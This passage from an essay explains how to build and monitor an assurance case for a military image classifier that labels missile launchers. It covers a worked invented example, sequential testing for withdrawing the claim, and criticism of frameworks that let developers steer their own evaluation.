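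Take the claim "labels scored above 0.95 are right at least 90 percent of the time in these conditions", for launcher labels. An invented case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| In the open, at least 95% of these labels are right | 59 range detections without an error, on withheld images | Only five launchers took part |
| Under nets, at least 80% are right | 14 range detections without an error | One type of net |
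| At most a third of these labels are for objects under nets | Recent reconnaissance | The enemy can buy more nets |
| Look-alikes are no more common than in the test | Survey of vehicles in the district | Harvest season brings out farm machinery |
| Performance doesn't collapse between the tested angles | 2,000 simulated images, with real pairs at three angles | The simulator may be wrong between those angles |
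| The fielded software is the tested software | Matching file signatures and logged scores | An unreported change to the sensor |

The number in the claim comes from the first three rows. If two-thirds of the labels are for objects in the open and one-third are for objects under nets, the share correct is at least 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.90, which meets the claim with no margin. If half the labels were for objects under nets, the guaranteed share would drop to 87.5 percent, even though the classifier would be no worse. The two range results each hold at the 95 percent statistical confidence level, so both hold together at a level of at least 90 percent.

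In this case, simulation has the modest role of searching for failures at angles between those tested, and any failure it finds can then be checked on the range. This is safer than using 2,000 simulated successes to replace missing field trials, because a simulator that models reflections wrongly can still identify an angle worth testing.

### Monitoring that would withdraw the claim

The claim holds only under the conditions it specifies, and conditions in the field change. Kapusta and colleagues propose making assurance depend on whether the system continues to operate within its scope, with reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting after fielding. It also tells testers to enable "timely detection of data drift" and to support automatic alert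 or disengage systems.

Some triggers can be checked without knowing what an object really was. In the invented case, the claim should lapse if more than a third of high-scoring labels are for objects under nets, if the sensor views the ground at an untested angle, or if the software changes. A fall in the average score is another warning, but steady scores are weak evidence that confidence is still calibrated, as the car radar experiment showed.

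Other triggers need the truth about a random sample of labels. For a rare target these trickle in, so it makes sense to update the verdict after each one. A sequential probability ratio test does this. To tell a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time from one that is right 85 percent of the time, the tester keeps a running total:

- add ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for each wrong label
- subtract ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11 for each right label

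If the total reaches 2.89, the claim is withdrawn automatically. Three errors in the first six labels are enough to reach this limit, as are four in the first 17. If the total falls to −2.25, which takes 21 right labels in a row from the start, the classifier passes and the count begins again. These limits give roughly a 5 percent chance of withdrawing a good classifier's claim in each round, and a 10 percent chance of passing the bad one. Testing this way can save time. In an example from the U.S. Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, a sequential test rejected a claimed failure rate after 4 failures in 11 runs, where a test of fixed size would have needed 50 runs.

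Withdrawing the claim should have the same effect as failing the acceptance test: the software stops putting launchers forward for attack.

### Arguing toward a chosen conclusion

The obvious criticism of assurance cases is that they start from the conclusion. Someone who sets out to show that a classifier is safe will look for supporting evidence and may stop once there is enough. The wording of the 2025 framework adds to this problem. It defines an assurance case as an argument "demonstrating that an assurance claim is true", and developers are told to keep iterating until they obtain acceptance. A system also counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the claim, so the criterion depends on their beliefs rather than on the system itself.

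The framework also gives developers considerable influence over how their case is judged. It sets no required level of performance and no test method, and it has developers establish the criteria that others will use to judge the case. A developer could give simulated trials full weight, describe the conditions to fit the successful tests, and leave out a day of range tests that went badly.

Kapusta and colleagues partly answer this objection. Under their framework, the review methods and types of evidence are specified in the first phase, before most of the testing. Testers and operators must be able to see which data support each claim, and approval depends on continued oversight. Officials will also argue from a few good tests to a decision to field the system whether or not there is a written case, but writing the argument down lets critics challenge it.

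This is persuasive only if the buyer fills the gaps in the framework. Before testing starts, the contract should set the claim, the weight given to simulated trials and the result that would refute the claim. The case should list every failed attempt. The framework also doesn't specify who should review the case. The operational test agency would be a good choice, particularly if it assigned someone to argue that the claim is false.
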